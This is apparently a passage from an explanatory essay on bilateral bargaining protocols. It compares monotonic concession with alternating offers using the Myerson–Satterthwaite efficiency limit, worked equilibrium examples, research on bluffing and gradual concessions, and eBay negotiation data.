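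The theorem also depends on its assumptions. Suppose the object is worth either $1 or $4 to the seller and either $0 or $3 to the buyer. A fixed price of $2 then produces every beneficial trade, and nobody gains by lying. The theorem doesn't apply because values between these extremes are impossible. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that the values of money and the object add up, and show that efficient trade is possible if the agents' utilities do not respond too strongly to their private information. The theorem covers only one object, whereas Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, study negotiations over two assets.

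### How much the best protocol can capture

Suppose again that both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The buyer's is higher half the time, and the difference then averages $33.33. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that under any protocol, the trades that take place must have an average gain of at least $50. The agents therefore have to miss some of the less valuable trades. If they trade only when the gain is at least g, the average gain per trade is

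g + (100 − g)/3

This equals 50 when g is 25, so the best possible protocol produces a trade only when the gain is at least $25, a quarter of the range. Such trades occur with probability 9/32 and gain $50 on average. The protocol therefore yields an average of $14.06 per negotiation, which is 27/32 (84%) of the $16.67 available. The agents miss 44% of the beneficial trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

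A single round of sealed offers can reach this limit. In a game analyzed by Chatterjee and Samuelson, the buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, they choose these prices:

seller's price = $25 + 2/3 × seller's valuation

buyer's price = $8.33 + 2/3 × buyer's valuation

If the object is worth $80 to the buyer and $40 to the seller, the buyer names $61.67, the seller names $51.67, and they trade at the midpoint, $56.67. If it is worth only $60 to the buyer, the buyer names $48.33, which is below the seller's $51.67, so they don't trade, although trading would have gained them $20 in total.

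These strategies are not stable if the agents can continue negotiating. Under a monotonic concession protocol, the buyer with a valuation of $60 would see the seller's price of $51.67 and accept it in the next round, gaining $8.33. A seller who expected this would open with a higher price. The theorem therefore sets a maximum for the protocol but does not show that agents using it will reach that maximum.

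A fixed price is a useful benchmark for both protocols. If the agents can only accept or refuse a price of $50, neither has any reason to lie. In the uniform example, they trade a quarter of the time and gain $50 on average when they do, which yields 75% of the possible gains. Haggling is worth the trouble there only if it captures more than that. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, finds that a fixed price can capture at least half the possible gains when the seller's median valuation is below the buyer's.

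Whoever runs the negotiation should not profit from the spread between the two prices. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, in the uniform example, a broker who maximizes its own profit would allow a trade only when the gain is at least $50. This would halve the total gains from trade, and the broker would keep half of what remained.

### Delay and feigned toughness

Under alternating offers, an agent that refuses an offer loses only time, so it can use delay to bluff. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100, expects the seller to drop the price to $60 after a refusal, and loses 10% of its gain by waiting a round. Waiting is worth 0.9 × $40 = $36, so the buyer refuses any price above $64. If the seller asks for $70, both this buyer and one who values the item at $65 refuse, so the seller cannot tell them apart.

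A long delay is more informative, because the buyer with less to gain also loses less by waiting. Jarque, Ponsatí and Sakovics note in *Mediation* that conceding hurts an agent in two ways, by reducing its share and by revealing that its position is weaker than it seemed.

In a model by Abreu and Gul, each side has some chance of being irrationally stubborn, and rational agents imitate the stubborn ones to avoid revealing weakness. According to Jarque and colleagues, an agent that makes any concession in this model has to concede fully, because it has shown that it was only pretending to be stubborn. *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining* (Send and Serena, 2022) describes how Embrey and others tested the model in a laboratory. Participants knew that they might be facing a computer that would never concede. They imitated the computer's demands, which led to costly delays. After the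 experimenters introduced a computer that demanded 20, many more people demanded 20.

Ausubel and Deneckere proved that, even with bluffing, bargaining over time can come close to the theoretical limit on efficiency. This requires strategies in which an agent's behavior does not change steadily with its valuation. Jarque and colleagues, who cite the proof, doubt that people commonly use such strategies.

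### Extreme openings and refusals to move

A monotonic concession protocol makes delay riskier, because negotiation ends after a round without a concession. Suppose a buyer has reached $50, a seller has reached $60, and these are the only two prices left. The item is worth $80 to an eager buyer and $65 to a reluctant one. It is worth $30 to an eager seller and $45 to a reluctant one. Each side has a 60% chance of being eager, and a coin toss decides between crossed offers. The agents' gains are:

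| | If the other side concedes | If the other side stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Eager agent concedes | $25 | $20 |
| Eager agent stands firm | $30 | $0 |
| Reluctant agent concedes | $10 | $5 |
| Reluctant agent stands firm | $15 | $0 |

In the only equilibrium where buyers and sellers behave alike, eager agents concede and reluctant ones stand firm. An eager agent expects $23 from conceding and $18 from standing firm, while a reluctant agent expects $8 from conceding and $9 from standing firm. Two reluctant agents meet 16% of the time, and their negotiation ends in conflict even though both would gain at either price.

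This loss comes from the rule that ends the negotiation after a round without concessions. Under alternating offers, the two reluctant agents could have tried again, with some delay. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not explain the loss, because the buyer's valuation is always at least $20 above the seller's. A fixed price of $50 would have produced a trade every time.

The same rule encourages extreme opening offers. With a minimum step of $1, a buyer that opens at $10 can make 40 concessions before it reaches $50, but a buyer that opens at $40 can make only ten. The lower opening lets the buyer keep negotiating with $1 concessions while it waits for the seller to move further. It also avoids an overgenerous first offer, which the buyer could not take back. If the protocol requires agents to declare their tasks or valuations, they can also declare them falsely, as described earlier.

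### When concessions are binding

Economists have studied several kinds of bargaining in which past offers limit later ones. In *On the Role of Arbitration in Negotiations* (Compte and Jehiel, 1995), two agents take turns dividing a sum of money. On its turn, an agent either concedes part of the amount still in dispute or calls an arbitrator, who divides the rest equally. Concessions are final, and arbitration costs each agent c.

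Compte and Jehiel find that no concession in equilibrium exceeds 4c. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the reason is as follows. Let R be the amount in dispute. Agent 1 can get R/2 − c by calling the arbitrator. If it concedes x instead, agent 2 can call the arbitrator and get

x + (R − x)/2 − c = R/2 + x/2 − c

Agent 2 will not settle for less, so agent 1 can expect at most R/2 − x/2 + c. This is at least as good as calling the arbitrator only if x is at most 4c. If arbitration costs each agent $2, no concession can exceed $8, and the agents need at least 13 concessions to divide $100 without an arbitrator.

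*Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004) generalizes this result. Either agent can leave at any time, and each concession raises what the other agent would get by leaving. If leaving is less efficient than agreeing, the agents have to concede gradually.

This explanation does not apply to the standard monotonic concession protocol, in which conflict is worth 0 whatever the agents have offered. It would apply if a failed negotiation went to an arbitrator or court that took the last offers into account. A designer who wants larger concessions could keep those offers confidential.

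Fershtman and Seidmann (1993), in *Deadline effects and inefficient delay in bargaining with endogenous commitment*, assume that an agent that has refused an offer cannot later accept a poorer one. If the agents are patient enough, they delay agreement until the deadline. Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina (2007) stress that this delay requires both the commitment and a deadline.

A ban on retreat has a similar effect. Suppose agent 1 offers agent 2 $40 and agent 2 refuses. Fershtman and Seidmann's rule prevents agent 2 from later accepting $39, while a ban on retreat prevents agent 1 from later offering it. In both cases, agent 2 will get at least $40 from any agreement, so agent 1 has a reason to save its generous offers for later.

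The similarity is only partial, because agents in Fershtman and Seidmann's model can wait for the deadline without conceding. A monotonic concession protocol would end their negotiation after one round in which neither agent conceded. If the protocol also has a deadline, agents are more likely to make token concessions early and large ones at the end.

Jarque and colleagues' model comes closer to a monotonic concession protocol, because both valuations are private and agents cannot withdraw offers. The model has no rule that ends the negotiation after a stalemate, and the agents concede because waiting costs them money. They send their offers to a mediator, who reveals nothing until the offers are compatible.

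One case in the model matches the uniform example, but with valuations between $25 and $75 instead of $0 and $100. The average gain available is $8.33. If $50 is the only usable price, the agents gain $6.25 on average, or 75% of that. If they can also use $37.50 and $62.50, more pairs can eventually agree, but they take longer, and the average gain falls to about $4.70, or 56% of what is available. Adding possible compromises can therefore make agents worse off when each is waiting for the other to concede.

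Keeping concessions secret can help because it lets an agent offer a compromise without appearing weak. Jarque and colleagues cite earlier work by Ponsatí on face-to-face bargaining with three possible agreements. In that setting, if the agents respond only to the current offers and what they believe about each other, they never use the compromise, and one side gives in completely.

The mediator's ban on withdrawals is also useful. Jarque and colleagues argue that without it, agents would make a compromise offer briefly from time to time, to see whether the other side was offering it too, rather than leave it open. This would work only if both happened to try at once.

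### Evidence from eBay and other markets

*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) studied bargaining over more than 25 million eBay listings. The seller posts an asking price, and each side can then make up to three offers. About a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as models with known preferences predict. Most of the others ended in a later agreement or no agreement. Buyers and sellers conceded gradually and tended to match each other's concessions, which existing models could not explain.

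Retreats were rare, even though the site did not prevent them. Send and Serena, who use the same data, find that about 1.17% of negotiations contained an offer outside the range between the two previous ones. Some of these may not be true retreats. For example, a seller who goes from $100 to $120 after a bid of $80 may have agreed to sell two items. But most negotiations were too short for a seller to retreat, since 58% ended before the seller made a counteroffer. Even if all these offers occurred in the other 42%, they would affect only about 2.8% of those negotiations. A ban on retreat would therefore have changed little on eBay, though it might matter more in longer negotiations.

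Send and Serena also examine how often sellers refuse to concede. In 6.7 million negotiations with at least one counteroffer from the seller, 1.31% of sellers responded to the buyer's first offer by repeating their asking price, and 5.31% repeated a price at some point. Sellers who repeated their asking price reached fewer agreements and did not get significantly different prices when they did agree. This correlation doesn't show that repeating the price caused the failures.

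Sellers were most likely to stand firm when the buyer's first offer was very low or close to the asking price. A generous offer may suggest that the buyer will pay more. Send and Serena also describe work by Green and Plunkett, who used the eBay data to train software to bargain. A nearly optimal strategy for their buyer was to offer two-thirds of the asking price and accept any counteroffer.

Buyers and sellers often split the difference between the last two offers. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, find this pattern in seven settings, including used-car sales, injury insurance claims and auto rickshaw rides. The habit gives agents another reason to open with extreme offers, which a ban on retreat does not prevent. If both sides expect to settle at the midpoint, a seller who raises the opening price by $10 gains $5.

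The eBay data do not show how much of the possible gain the parties missed, because nobody observed their valuations. Only 32% of the negotiations with a counteroffer from the seller ended in agreement, but in many of the others there may have been no price that suited both sides. In the uniform example, even the best possible protocol produces a trade only 28% of the time.

None of these studies tests the same agents under both complete protocols. Winoto and colleagues' simulations come closest, because they compare bargaining with and without withdrawals. But they omit the rule that ends a negotiation after a round without concessions, and that rule caused all the failures in the example with reluctant agents. A direct test would give the same buyers and sellers the same private valuations under both protocols and measure how much of the possible gain they capture after subtracting losses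 from delay.

In the table, "proved" marks results that follow from the rules or from a formal model, "measured" marks results from experiments and field data, and "conjectured" marks plausible predictions that still need testing.

| | Monotonic concession | Alternating offers |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency in the uniform example | At most 27/32 of the possible gain (proved); probably less in practice (conjectured) | At most 27/32 (proved); people probably fall short of it (conjectured) |
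| Openings for manipulation | False declarations, where the protocol requires declarations (proved); extreme opening offers and token concessions (conjectured) | Delay and imitation of stubborn negotiators (measured) |
| Disclosure | None for price alone; with several issues, the other-side test requires knowledge of the other agent's preferences (proved) | None required by the rules (proved) |
| Rounds | Limited if the number of deals is finite (proved); often many (conjectured) | Unlimited without a deadline (proved); an average of 1.66 offers on eBay, where each side can make three (measured) |
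| Risk of breakdown | One round without a concession ends the negotiation, even if both sides could gain (proved) | A refusal need not end the negotiation (proved); 68% of eBay negotiations with a seller's counteroffer ended without agreement (measured) |
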